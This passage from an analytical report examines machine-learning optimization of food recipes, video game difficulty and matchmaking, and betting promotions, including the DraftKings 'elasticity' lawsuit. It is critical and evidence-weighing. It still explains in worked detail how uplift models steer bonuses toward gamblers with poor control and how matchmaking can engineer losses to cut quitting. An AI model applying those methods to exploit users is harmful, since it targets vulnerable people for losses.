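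Both methods ranked ethyl acetate first. This fruity compound is often considered less important by brewers than related compounds. SHAP ranked ethanol second and lactic acid fourth. Only six of SHAP's top 15 properties were also among the 15 most correlated with appreciation, so simple correlations would have missed some of them. Lactic acid is one example, because sour beers form a separate, well-liked cluster that a single correlation across all beers does not detect.

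These rankings show what the model's predictions depend on, which may differ from the real causes. Ethanol ranks high partly because reviewers dislike alcohol-free beer. Ethyl acetate tends to rise and fall with ethanol and with other fruity compounds, so its ranking may reflect their effects.

The researchers therefore ran a blind test. They added a mixture of the top compounds and some related ones to a blond beer, then served it next to an untreated sample. Trained tasters significantly preferred the treated beer, including when the researchers left ethanol out of the mixture and when they treated an alcohol-free beer. For a result to be statistically significant, the treated beer had to be preferred in at least 15 comparisons in tests with 20, or at least 11 in tests with 13.

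This is good evidence that the mixture improved these two beers. It is weaker evidence of the model's value, because both beers started with low scores and the researchers did not compare the mixture with one that a brewer had chosen by experience. The dose is also unclear, because the paper's results section gives the target as the 95th percentile for the style, while its methods section gives it as the style's average.

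The model also has a flaw that matters more for designing recipes than for predicting scores. As the amount of a compound increases, predicted liking levels off but never falls, even though too much ethyl acetate smells of nail polish. Commercial beers rarely contain too much of any compound, so the model had no data from beyond the bliss point. A search that maximized its score would therefore keep adding more. The researchers avoided this problem by staying within concentrations found in real beers. To search more widely, a company would also have to brew and taste beers with too much of some compounds.

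Beer is also unusually convenient for this method. In Springer Nature Communities' *Online reviews can shape the food of the future*, members of the team write that the chemistry of a drink is straightforward to change, while that of a complex food is much harder. For example, a biscuit cannot be made crisper by mixing in an ingredient after baking.

### Plant-based dairy and burgers

In November 2026 the trade press reported that AI had improved the "sensory performance" of plant-based dairy by up to 29%. The figure comes from *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (Thomas, Zaverdinos et al., 2026). Seven of the twelve authors work for Proxy Foods AI, which sells software for developing food products.

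For a plant-based yogurt, an agent built on a language model chose seven ingredients from a database of about 88,000. A method called Bayesian optimization then worked out the amounts. It fits a surrogate model that gives every untested recipe both a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty, and uses the two to decide what to try next. A common rule is to pick the recipe with the greatest expected improvement,

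$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f_{\text{best}},\ 0)\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the unknown score of recipe $x$ and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best score so far. A recipe can do well on this rule because the model predicts a high score or because the model is so unsure that a high score is possible. The laboratory made three recipes per round for ten rounds, and five trained tasters scored each one from 0 to 15 on four attributes.

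| Attribute | Target | First recipe | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Creaminess | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tanginess | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Uniformity | 13 | 13 | 12.5 |

The overall score measures how close a recipe comes to the target. The first recipe missed by a total of 14 points out of a possible 60, which gives 1 − 14/60 = 0.767. The best recipe missed by half a point and scored 0.992, an increase of 29%. The baseline was the agent's own first attempt, and the study did not compare the result with a yogurt on sale. The score does not include liking, so a yogurt with a creaminess of 8 would have lost points even if everyone had preferred it. The 26% improvement for plant-based cottage cheese is the same kind of figure.

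About two-thirds of the yogurt's improvement came from the first batch, which spread recipes across the range of possible amounts before the optimizer had chosen any. A professional food scientist who started from the same recipe and had about the same laboratory time, 40 hours, reached 0.867. But the scientist had no experience with plant-based dairy and tasted only 10 recipes, compared with the system's 30. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, the best of many noisy scores is biased upwards, and the bias is larger with 30 recipes than with 10.

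The researchers also tested how much of this work language models can do alone, using simulated tasks in which the goal was to match the nutrients of meat and dairy products. The models were good at choosing ingredients but worse at setting amounts. When the scores were noisy, as tasting scores are, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped improving after the first batch. Three agents that could write and run code never set up Bayesian optimization, even when told the software was installed. At least in this study, people still had to design the optimization loop and make and taste every real recipe.

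In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) trained a generative model on 2,216 burger recipes, used it to produce a million new ones and picked out a few for taste, environmental impact or nutrition. Their taste score was a crude proxy that favoured popular combinations of ingredients. They then measured liking by serving the burgers in a restaurant to 101 people who did not know which was which.

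One of the two burgers chosen for taste scored 5.7 for overall liking, compared with 5.3 for the Big Mac, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The other beat the Big Mac only on flavour, and 40% of diners called it fatty, compared with 12% for the Big Mac. A bean burger chosen for nutrition had nearly twice the Big Mac's score on a healthy eating index, but its liking score was only 3.8. The same model generated all these recipes, and the fatty burger and the bean burger differed because the researchers used different scores to select them.

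### What food companies use AI for

Mondelez, which makes Oreo and Chips Ahoy, has given the most detailed account of using machine learning on recipes. Its food scientists specify qualities such as "buttery" or "vanilla intensity", and the tool proposes recipes that also account for cost and environmental impact, according to China Daily (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's reporter told Marketplace (2025) that the process is still fairly similar to the trial and error it replaced. Mondelez has used the tool on more than 70 products, including a gluten-free Golden Oreo and an updated Chips Ahoy recipe, according to Futurism. The company says that products now reach pilot or production trials four to five times faster and that people still taste every recipe, NDTV Food reports. The company's figures measure speed and do not show that people like the biscuits more or eat more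 of them.

Accounts of Nestlé and PepsiCo are vaguer. FoodNavigator's *PepsiCo, Danone & Nestlé* (2026) describes companies using AI mainly to forecast demand and anticipate problems, but also to develop products around trends such as gut health. PepsiCo is working with Siemens and NVIDIA on AI simulations of its supply chain, according to FoodBev Media. A consultancy whose clients include PepsiCo, Mondelez and Mars told Just Food that manufacturers use AI to analyse trends and test product concepts before launch. None of this is evidence that a company has optimized a recipe for overeating, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had, because companies increasingly keep formulations and test results in secure internal systems.

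The head of the consultancy Bright Green Partners made that last point. *AI is taking over R&D* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports the firm's widely quoted finding that around 90% of research and development leaders in food and drink "routinely" use AI. The article also credits Nestlé with cutting weeks from product development.

Another survey suggests that "routinely" is too strong. In early 2026, Turing Labs, which sells AI for product development, surveyed 290 senior leaders at American and European food and drink companies. It found that 91% were at least piloting AI, but only 19% had made it part of their routine work. AgFunderNews' *AI is everywhere in CPG R&D. But is it moving the needle?* adds that most of the activity was in generating concepts, basic research and summarizing. Of the leaders surveyed, 57% said that recipes from generative AI were too generic to use without a lot of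 rework. Turing Labs has a commercial interest in that answer, because it sells a specialized alternative to general-purpose chatbots.

A survey by the consultancy BCG and an industry network supports the same conclusion, though it covered only 39 executives from consumer goods companies and retailers. Of the consumer goods companies, 11% had scaled up their use of AI in taking products from idea to market. So nearly all large food companies probably use AI somewhere in product development, but perhaps only one in ten to one in five depends on it.

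### Liking and intake

None of these studies measured how much people ate or drank. The beer tasters compared two glasses, the yogurt panel scored attributes and the burger diners gave ratings. The same gap may be common in research on foods designed to have health benefits. *Artificial intelligence in functional food innovation* (Alkalbani, Shahin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies in that field and concluded that many of the AI systems had produced only computer predictions, with no experimental or clinical validation.

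The claim that AI makes food harder to stop eating is therefore an inference. It depends on AI making food more pleasant, which the beer and burger results modestly support, and on people eating more of what they find more pleasant, which is doubtful. In the feeding trial by Hall and colleagues, people overate on a diet they rated no more pleasant than the alternative.

AI could also raise intake more directly. Bayesian optimization works with any score, so a company could rate recipes by how much people eat at a sitting, or by repeat purchases, instead of by closeness to a target profile. If eating speed and energy density matter as much as the feeding trials suggest, this would probably lead to softer, more energy-dense recipes. These systems already adjust texture, since consistency was one of the yogurt's four targets and slipperiness one of the cottage cheese's six.

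Even a small effect can matter. According to the estimate reported with Hall's trial, people who ate 20% faster would eat 50–65 kcal more at a 500 kcal lunch. One practical obstacle is that measuring intake requires each person to eat a whole meal of each recipe, rather than the spoonful needed to measure flavour. Sales records avoid the need for test meals, but they only cover recipes already on sale.

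Researchers could fairly easily test whether optimizing a food for liking is enough to make people eat more of it. They could serve the original and optimized versions on different days, in unlimited portions, and weigh what people leave.

### Using the same method to cut sugar and salt

A company can also turn the problem around and look for the least sugar that keeps liking above a chosen floor:

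$$\min_s\ s \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(s) \ge L_{\min}$$

The invented bliss-point curve in the account of Moskowitz's work peaks at 70 with 10% sugar. If the company sets a floor of 65, it can cut sugar to about 6.8%, a reduction of nearly a third. With more ingredients it may be able to cut further, because other flavours can make up for some of the lost sweetness. The beer study is a real example, since the added compounds made an alcohol-free beer more appealing without any alcohol. Schreurs and colleagues encourage that use and strongly discourage using the technology to make harmful substances more appealing or addictive.

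*Predicting food taste with bound-driven optimization* (2026) applies such a limit to a chocolate-hazelnut spread. When the researchers capped sugar at 35% of the recipe, down from 50%, the optimizer raised hazelnuts from 13% to 23% and milk from 9% to 20%, and cut oil from 18% to 10%. The new spread would still be hyperpalatable, even though it looks like an improvement. With typical values for the ingredients, it would contain roughly 500 kcal per 100 g, with more than a quarter of the calories from sugar and at least 40% from fat, both well above the 20% thresholds. A cap on one nutrient still lets the optimizer adjust the others, including in ways that keep a recipe just inside a legal limit.

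The result also depends on the accuracy of the taste model. In a second case, aimed at reducing the salt in a pea soup, the model predicted a saltiness of 30.5 when the true value was 44. Two simpler models underestimated salty and savoury tastes by 12 to 24 points, so recipes designed with them would taste much saltier than intended.

Companies report more dramatic results. According to FoodBev Media, NotCo, which makes the formulation platform Giuseppe, says it cut the sugar in a drink by more than 80% in five weeks while fully matching the original's taste profile. This is a vendor's claim about an unnamed product, but it is plausible for a drink, where sweeteners can replace sugar without the loss of bulk that would ruin a biscuit.

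A healthier or greener recipe can taste worse when it is selected without regard to taste. The bean burger scored 1.5 points lower than the Big Mac on liking. A mushroom burger scored only half a point lower, with about one-fifteenth of the environmental impact. A company that wanted to sell either would presumably set a minimum for liking and accept a smaller gain in nutrition or sustainability.

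Commercial pressure tends to make recipes less healthy. A speaker at an Institute of Food Technologists event said that when a launch is a major investment, teams try to reduce risk, and recipes often end up higher in salt, sugar or fat. The speaker hoped that cheaper development would let companies try more ideas, including healthier ones. But it could also make recipes less healthy faster if teams compare them using a score that includes how much people like them but not nutrition.

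## Video games that adapt to keep people playing

The food studies did not measure how much people ate, but game studios can record every round people play. In 2017 researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game publishers, described how to use such records to keep people playing, either by adjusting the difficulty or by choosing their opponents. Studios now also use generative AI to build and tune levels, though they rarely disclose what objective they give it.

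### Difficulty that maximizes play

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, deal with games whose levels players must pass in order. They describe a player's position by the level $k$ and the number of the attempt $t$. After each round the player wins and moves up, loses and tries again, or quits, which the researchers define as not playing for seven days. The expected number of rounds from any position onwards is

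$$R_{k,t} = 1 + w(1-c_W)R_{k+1,1} + (1-w)(1-c_L)R_{k,t+1}$$

where the 1 counts the current round, $w$ is the chance of winning it, and $c_W$ and $c_L$ are the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss. EA took the quitting rates from earlier players at the same level and attempt. The calculation starts at the end of the game, where no rounds remain, and works backwards to find the best $w$ at every position, a method called dynamic programming.

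Because $R$ is linear in $w$, the best choice is always the easiest or the hardest setting available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player can expect 50 more rounds from the start of the next level and 51 from another try at this one, which they would still have to pass. If 1% of players quit after either result, a win leads to 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 further rounds and a loss to 0.99 × 51 = 50.5, so the system picks the hardest setting. If 5% quit after a loss, a loss leads to only about 48.5 rounds and the system picks the easiest. The system therefore makes players more likely to lose unless losing causes too many of them to quit. Xue and colleagues chose rounds as the objective partly to stop the system from making the game so easy that people rushed to the end.

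The researchers tested the method in a mobile match-three game, in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three of the same colour. Each round starts from one of 100 possible boards. On one level, players won 75% of rounds on the easiest board and 15% on the hardest. The system could therefore change the difficulty by choosing a different board instead of changing the level's goal, a change players would have noticed. The researchers wanted the adjustment to be invisible because they thought players would feel less accomplished if they knew they had been helped.

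In live A/B tests lasting about six months, the group with adjusted difficulty played 4.4–7.9% more rounds and 4.4–9.0% more minutes than the group with random boards. These are daily totals for each group, so they don't show whether individuals played for longer or more people stayed. Revenue did not change significantly, perhaps because the players the system kept were unlikely to spend. The system's personalization was limited, since it gave the same treatment to everyone on the same level and attempt.

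### Matchmaking that minimizes quitting

Most competitive online games try to match players of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that instead chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total predicted risk of quitting. It estimates this risk by predicting who is likely to win each possible match and how likely each player is to quit after each result.

Data from an EA game show why matchmaking designed to keep people playing can favour uneven matches. Among players who had just lost twice, 5.1% stopped playing for a week if they lost the next match, compared with about 2.7% if they won it. Among players who had just won twice, the figures were 4.9% after a loss and 3.7% after a win. A win therefore reduces the risk by 2.4 percentage points for the first group, but by only 1.2 points for the second.

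Suppose four people are waiting for a match. Two are strong players who have each lost their last two matches, and two are weak players who have each won their last two. Assume that equally skilled players each have a 50% chance of winning, that a strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time, and that there are no draws.

| Pairing | Risk for each strong player | Risk for each weak player | Sum for all four |
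|---|---|---|---|
| Strong v strong, weak v weak | 3.9% | 4.3% | 16.4% |
| Strong v weak, twice | 2.9% | 4.8% | 15.4% |

The matchmaking method chooses uneven matches, setting up the weak players to lose, and this reduces the expected number of people who quit by about 6%. Fair matching is the best way to keep players only in some cases, for example when quitting depends solely on the latest result and a draw keeps more players than a match with a winner and a loser.

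Chen and colleagues' published results come from a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. In pools of 200 to 500 players, their method kept 0.3% to about 1% more players after each round than skill matching did. In pools of 100, it kept 1.2% fewer. Chen and colleagues project that the gain could compound to 15% over 20 rounds, although only about half of the simulated players stayed after any one round. More seriously, they used the same model to choose the matches and to determine who quit, so the simulation could not have revealed errors in the model's predictions of how people react to losing.

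Later work has the same limitation. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* also accounts for players' dislike of losing and plans sequences of matches instead of one round at a time. Using 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess, the researchers estimated that this approach would raise engagement by 4–6% compared with matching players by skill, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). They also found that selling competitive advantages can increase engagement under some conditions, even though it makes games less fair.

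There is some evidence of commercial use. In *EnMatch* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese publisher NetEase report deploying an engagement-based system in two online games. Unlike the EA method, theirs also aims to keep matches fair. *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games* (Li, Qu and Xu, 2026), a working paper, proposes a system that adjusts the strength of game characters as well as the matches. It is not evidence that a studio does this.

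### Easier levels and higher spending

Free-to-play games earn money from advertisements and in-game purchases. A large randomized experiment found that, among players who were losing interest, an easier game earned more than a harder one, even though frustrated players can pay for help.

*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analysed a test that a mobile game company had run on about 330,000 players of a puzzle game similar to Candy Crush. All had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company made the game easier for a randomly chosen 42% of them by making matching pieces more likely to appear side by side. It used a simple activity rule, without machine learning, to give the most help to those who had played least.

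| Outcome | Usual difficulty | Eased difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won, first day | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person, first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase per 1,000 players, first day | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Over the following month, the treated players played on about one more day and for ten more rounds, a roughly 20% increase in engagement. They were less likely in any given round to use extras, which make a level easier. But they were more likely to pay at "gates", the points every 20 levels where players must wait five days or spend about $1 to continue. People who had just made good progress were apparently more willing to pay to keep going.

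Ascarza and colleagues estimate that easing the difficulty brought in $0.07–0.08 more per player over 30 days, about four-fifths of it from purchases. The figure is rough because they had to assume the advertising income and the average purchase price. Their retention results are more reliable.

Players who had been stuck on a level responded with more play than average, but they produced the smallest gain in revenue. Those who had spent money before level 20 produced more than twice the average gain. A studio trying to relieve frustration would therefore help different players from one trying to raise revenue, even if both used the same data and the same adjustment.

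Studios also use personalized offers, which Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* describes as probably the most widely used tool for raising engagement and spending in free-to-play games. Simple rules based on how recently, how often and how much a player has spent can achieve a lot. Studios mostly avoid charging people different prices for the same item, because players object when they find out. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for studios, also covers tests of prices, in-app purchases and loot boxes, which some countries restrict.

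### What studios have confirmed

Patents are a poor guide to what companies do. EA's 2019 patent on difficulty adjustment describes choosing a starting value for a level to keep users engaged for longer, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*. Xue and colleagues tested a similar method, which provides separate evidence of use. In 2017, EA also applied to patent a system, credited to Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, that predicts how long someone will play and makes parts of the game easier in response. A related patent for changing games in real time followed in 2022, but neither document shows that EA used the invention in a game.

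King, the Microsoft-owned studio behind Candy Crush Saga, has been more open than most about its use of AI. According to Fortune, King told reporters in 2025 that AI helps its designers create levels and update older ones so that players do not feel bored, stuck or frustrated. The game then had more than 18,700 levels, and its general manager said that reworking that many without AI would be extremely difficult. Sahar Asadi, who heads the studio's AI Labs, says in mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga* that AI helps with practically every new level and that bots play levels before release to measure their difficulty.

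Microsoft's *The Art & Science of Evergreen Games* (2026) reports that King had to rebalance about 18,000 levels when it introduced a new game piece, and that it built systems to automate tuning decisions. The automation may also have affected jobs. Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that planned layoffs at King targeted the level-design team that had helped develop the company's AI tool.

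These statements show that King uses AI to tune difficulty at a very large scale, but not whether it judges a level by enjoyment, return visits or spending. A less frustrating level might do well on all three, but the Ascarza results suggest that the best adjustments would differ for each.

Other recent disclosures are mostly about making games faster. Roblox, a platform where users build and play games, said that more than 80% of its top 100 games by hours played used AI in their creation in October 2026. *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* (Takahashi, 2026) also reports that a game made almost entirely with AI reached the platform's top ten by number of simultaneous players. Across the industry, 40% of developers use generative AI and more than half think it is bad for the industry, according to a report from the organizers of the Game Developers Conference, covered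 in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (Lane, 2026).

Some companies now also sell tools that automate the optimization loop. In October 2026 the games company Playgama launched a suite that it says lets AI agents analyse, refine and update games on their own (Smith, 2026, *Playgama launches a suite of tools that lets AI agents analyze, refine*). This is the vendor's description and does not show that the agents make games more compelling.

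*Beyond Asking* (2026) describes a prototype that generates personalized levels for a shooting game. The system infers what a player wants from how they play and creates a level, which a bot tests. If the level is too easy or too hard, the system edits it and the bot plays again, until the measured difficulty is within 0.06 of a target. Adding more weak enemies and more gunfire had little effect beyond a certain point, so the system switched to enemies that aimed at the player and stayed on screen longer. A studio could replace the difficulty target with predicted playing time.

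### Enjoyment and fairness

Defenders of adaptive games point out that a single difficulty setting suits few people. Beginners get stuck on levels that experts find dull, and someone who enjoys a challenge at first may be miserable by the thirtieth attempt. Columbia Business School recommends making games easier for players who are at risk of leaving, and prioritizing their engagement over immediate revenue. Designers can also use the data to fix badly made levels. When EA's system kept recommending easier boards for a level, the designers knew to lower its standard difficulty for everyone.

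This defence of easier puzzles is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that players enjoy adaptive games more. *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, a review by Guo, Thawonmas and Ren, found mixed results and criticizes the field for relying too heavily on flow theory, which holds that people become absorbed when a challenge matches their skill. The EA and Ascarza experiments recorded play and spending, which measure wanting. Neither reported asking players whether they liked the game more.

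The defence is weaker for matchmaking. Making a puzzle easier doesn't hurt other players, but when the system arranges for one person to win a match, someone else has to lose it. Supporters reply that strict skill matching is hard on players too, because many of them lose about half their matches however much they improve. Xiao Lei, who worked on the Lichess study, says that well-designed matchmaking can keep people playing longer without sacrificing overall balance. But players who think their matches are even cannot judge that trade-off if the studio hides it.

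### Gaming disorder and playing time

The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder as a diagnosis. People with the disorder lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other parts of life and continue despite harm. This pattern normally lasts at least a year and seriously affects their work, education or relationships. Playing for long hours is not enough for a diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association lists a similar condition, internet gaming disorder, only as a subject for further research.

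Estimates of how common gaming disorder is depend heavily on the questionnaire. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens et al., 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people have it, or about 2% counting only studies with stricter sampling. *Internet Gaming Disorder* (Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama, 2017) surveyed nearly 19,000 people in four countries and found that 0.3–1.0% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis. Even the low estimates would amount to millions of people worldwide, though they are a small minority of players.

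Playing longer does not seem to do most people much harm. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre et al., 2022) combined surveys of 38,935 players with publishers' records of their play over six weeks. It found little or no effect of playing time on well-being, and estimated that a typical player would have to play about 10 more hours per day to notice a difference. Reasons for playing mattered more. People who played for enjoyment tended to feel better, and those who felt they had to play tended to feel worse. The study covered seven games, none of them a mobile puzzle game, and a few players could be harmed even if the average effect is small.

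The extra play in the Ascarza experiment was tiny by comparison. A round lasted about two minutes, so ten more rounds added roughly 20 minutes over a month, among people who had been playing for less than 40 minutes a week. This is very unlikely to have caused gaming disorder in many of them. EA's test is harder to judge because it covered the game's players in general. A 9% rise in total minutes would be harmless if it came from occasional players staying a little longer, but more worrying if it came from people who were already playing late into the night. Xue and colleagues do not break down the increase by how much people played before, although EA's records would have made this possible. Lawsuits over game addiction could force studios to produce such a breakdown.

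## Online betting offers chosen by machine learning

Betting companies record every deposit, stake and result, and they earn their money directly from what customers lose. They can use machine learning on those records to decide who gets a bonus, how large it is and when it arrives. Former employees of DraftKings, one of the two biggest online sportsbooks in the United States, say the company built a model to do this. A customer has sued over it, and DraftKings denies wrongdoing. A randomized trial found that people bet less when companies stop messaging them, but it did not test AI.

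### What betting companies use AI for

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces Australia's online gambling law, reviewed what companies, journalists and researchers had published up to December 2025 about the gambling industry's uses of AI. Its report, *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), sorts these uses into four groups: setting odds, personalizing promotions and services, creating content and features, and detecting harmful or fraudulent play.

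Betting companies first used machine learning to set odds. A model estimates the chance of each result, and the company adds a margin. If two teams are evenly matched, a fair bet of $1 would return $2 on a win. If the company returns $1.90 instead, it keeps an average of 5 cents of each dollar bet. Models can now price a bet almost instantly from live data on injuries, weather and betting activity. This lets companies offer odds on many more outcomes, such as how many goals one player scores, which gives customers more chances to bet.

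Companies also use AI to personalize what each customer sees. Sportsbet, which has close to half of Australia's online betting market, uses recommendation engines to choose the content and odds on a customer's home page. Tabcorp, the second-largest company, uses AI tools to fill its app with new offers for every customer each day, based on their behaviour, their interests and the time of year. ACMA also reproduces a Facebook advertisement that combined a potential customer's favourite team with discounted odds.

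More recently, companies have begun using generative AI to make advertisements, design games and run chatbots. In 2025 Sportsbet launched a chatbot that imitated a football commentator and had reportedly been trained to promote the company "subtly". Companies also use other models to look for fraud or signs that a customer is coming to harm.

ACMA cautions that some commentary on AI in gambling is speculative and that some companies are reluctant to disclose what they do. Its report is therefore a better guide to what companies use AI for than to how well it works. An executive at the games supplier Bragg Gaming calls AI's potential to boost engagement "nothing short of extraordinary", but the report includes no measurements to support this claim. ACMA also states that personalized advertisements get more clicks, citing a blog post by HubSpot, which sells marketing software.

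The evidence on Tabcorp comes from its supplier, the data company Databricks, which says its tools helped more customers receive offers they were likely to use. That is a weak measure of success even for Tabcorp. To make money from bonuses, a company has to know whose betting they will change, and someone who was going to bet $100 anyway will use a bonus and still bet $100.

### How an uplift model chooses customers

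Uplift models make that prediction. Suppose a company keeps 10% of what customers bet and is considering a bonus that costs it $3. The bonus would raise customer A's weekly bets from $100 to $110 and customer B's from $40 to $90.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets without the bonus | $100 | $40 |
| Bets with the bonus | $110 | $90 |
| Extra bets | $10 | $50 |
| Company's 10% of the extra bets | $1 | $5 |
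| Cost of the bonus | $3 | $3 |
| Company's gain | −$2 | +$2 |

A model that predicted total betting would choose A, who bets more with or without the bonus. An uplift model chooses B. In general, the expected gain from making an offer to a customer with characteristics $x$ is

$$G(x) = m\,[S_1(x) - S_0(x)] - c$$

where $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the customer's expected bets with and without the offer, $m$ is the company's share of each bet and $c$ is the cost of the offer. Here the company breaks even when the bonus produces $30 of extra bets.

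The company cannot observe the same person in the same week both with and without a bonus, so it estimates the bonus's effect with an A/B test. It gives the bonus to a random half of its customers, then fits one model to those who received it and another to those who did not. The difference between the two models' predictions for a new customer is the estimated uplift. Random assignment is important because past bonuses usually went to people the marketing team already expected to respond, and an effect estimated from those records can partly reflect differences between the customers who got bonuses and those who did not.

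Reversing the signs of the figures in the table gives the customers' gains and losses. B loses an extra $5 on average and receives a bonus worth $3, so B ends up $2 poorer. A loses an extra $1, receives $3 and ends up $2 richer. As long as the bonus is worth as much to the customer as it costs the company, the company's gain from an offer equals the customer's loss. An accurate uplift model therefore sends bonuses only to customers whose extra losses would exceed the value of the bonus.

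Betting companies reply that customers are paying for entertainment. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) reports that Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gambling officer, made this argument to the New York Times, and that an industry representative made it to CBS News. If B enjoys the extra $50 of betting and can afford it, $2 is a low price for the evening. But neither the calculation above nor the model measures enjoyment, so the model would score B the same way if B had spent the evening trying to stop.

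### Finding people with poor control

A company can send a disproportionate share of its offers to problem gamblers without trying to identify them, if they respond to offers more strongly than other customers do. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 customers have poor control over their gambling, and that the company has no record of which ones. A bonus would lead 60 of those 100 people to bet at least $30 more, but only 90 of the other 900. A model that accurately predicted who would bet that much more would send the bonus to 150 customers, and 40% of them would have poor control, four times their share of the customer base.

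These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. No column in the data is headed "poor control", but the model uses late-night deposits, bets that grow after a loss and sudden returns after a few days away to predict that a customer will respond to bonuses. Deleting one of these columns would not help much, because the others carry similar information.

To protect the vulnerable customers, the company would have to predict who they are and take them off the list. In this example, it would lose 40% of its profitable offers. If a company judges its marketing team by revenue from promotions, the team has a good reason not to want such a prediction.

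An important exception is someone with a severe gambling problem who bets everything they have whether or not a bonus arrives. Their uplift is zero, so the model would not select them for a bonus. It selects people whose gambling depends on a prompt, including some who are trying to cut down. A customer who has stopped betting but would stake $60 if offered a bonus is worth $3 to the company after the cost of the bonus, which is more than B.

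A former employee of FanDuel, DraftKings' largest rival, told CBS News that the company used customer data to target people who were taking a break from gambling. This is one person's account, and FanDuel told Congress that it does not contact customers during a formal timeout or exclusion. That statement does not cover the many people who take a break by just closing the app.

Some professional gamblers also seem to believe that betting companies reward signs of poor control. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against DraftKings and FanDuel, cites a report that professionals program bots to open their betting apps in the middle of the night, as a compulsive gambler might, to attract better offers. Professionals have money at stake and would presumably drop the trick if it never worked. But they could be wrong about why it works, since any company might reward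 customers who open its app often.

### The DraftKings class action

The fullest public account of a model like this comes from a New York Times investigation published on 19 September 2026. Eleven days later, a customer from West Virginia filed a proposed class action, *Vest v. DraftKings*, in federal court in Boston, where DraftKings is based. According to *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026), the complaint takes most of its account of the model from the newspaper, which interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed internal memos, presentations, Slack messages and betting records from experiments on customers.

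According to the complaint, DraftKings began building the model in mid-2023 for its online casino and started on similar ones for sports betting at around the same time. The casino model used dozens of pieces of information about each customer, including how often they played, their daily balance and how much they typically lost relative to what they wagered. It also used another model's estimate of how likely the customer was to stop gambling. The model then gave each customer a score, which was higher the more DraftKings expected them to lose for each promotion it offered.

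Employees called the score "elasticity", economists' term for how strongly people respond to a change such as a price cut. In the example above, A loses an extra $1 for a $3 bonus, or 33 cents per dollar of promotion, while B loses an extra $5, or $1.67 per dollar. The company makes money when a customer's extra losses exceed $1 per dollar of promotion. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst whose job was to test the model on real customers, described the same threshold to the Times as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If so, he said, the answer was to "open the floodgates".

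DraftKings labelled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. The plaintiff alleges that the company sent "elastic" customers extra emails, texts, notifications and offers to keep them betting.

The complaint also covers a model that DraftKings did not use. Jake Shannin, another former employee, told the Times that his team could predict better than chance, even with simple rules, which customers would end up needing an intervention. The team was due to present its model to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting was cancelled on the day. Two former employees said the company had shelved two other attempts. Two more said they had warned that the marketing projects could exploit problem gamblers and were told not to add protections.

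DraftKings disputes this interpretation. Kalani said its marketing tools were no different from those other companies use to attract customers. She said the company's leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling because it "wasn't evidence-based", and that the existing system was a better method. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November 2026, the company denied targeting customers who are likely to lose, in response to three Democratic members of Congress, but withheld figures on losses and revenue.

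Kalani is right that the technique is ordinary. A clothing shop can use an uplift model to find people who will buy a coat only with a discount. But the shop's customer gets a coat, while the gambling customer's extra spending consists of expected losses. The denial to Congress is also hard to assess without the missing figures. Nearly all customers of an online casino lose in the long run. A company could therefore truthfully say that it selects people for responding to promotions, not for losing, and still send most of its bonuses to the people whose losses the bonuses increase most.

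The evidence is quite strong that DraftKings built and tested a model that ranked customers by expected loss per promotion. A named person who worked on the model has described it, reporters saw internal documents, and Kalani defended such tools as normal instead of denying they existed. For the reasons given above, it is reasonable to infer that the model picked out people with gambling problems, but confirming this would require DraftKings' own records.

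The legal claim is narrower than the newspaper story and rests on DraftKings' privacy notices. In them, the company tells customers that it "may use" their information to assess whether they are playing responsibly. The plaintiff argues that this was part of the agreement he accepted, and that DraftKings broke the agreement by using the same information to find people who would keep losing. The word "may" could weaken his claim, since it reads more like permission than a promise. He also says DraftKings never told customers about the model.

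He reports receiving about 70 or more messages in roughly 30 days, including offers that came when he had not bet for a few days. That shows persistent marketing, but a simple rule that emails anyone inactive for three days would produce the same pattern. He has not shown what score the model gave him.

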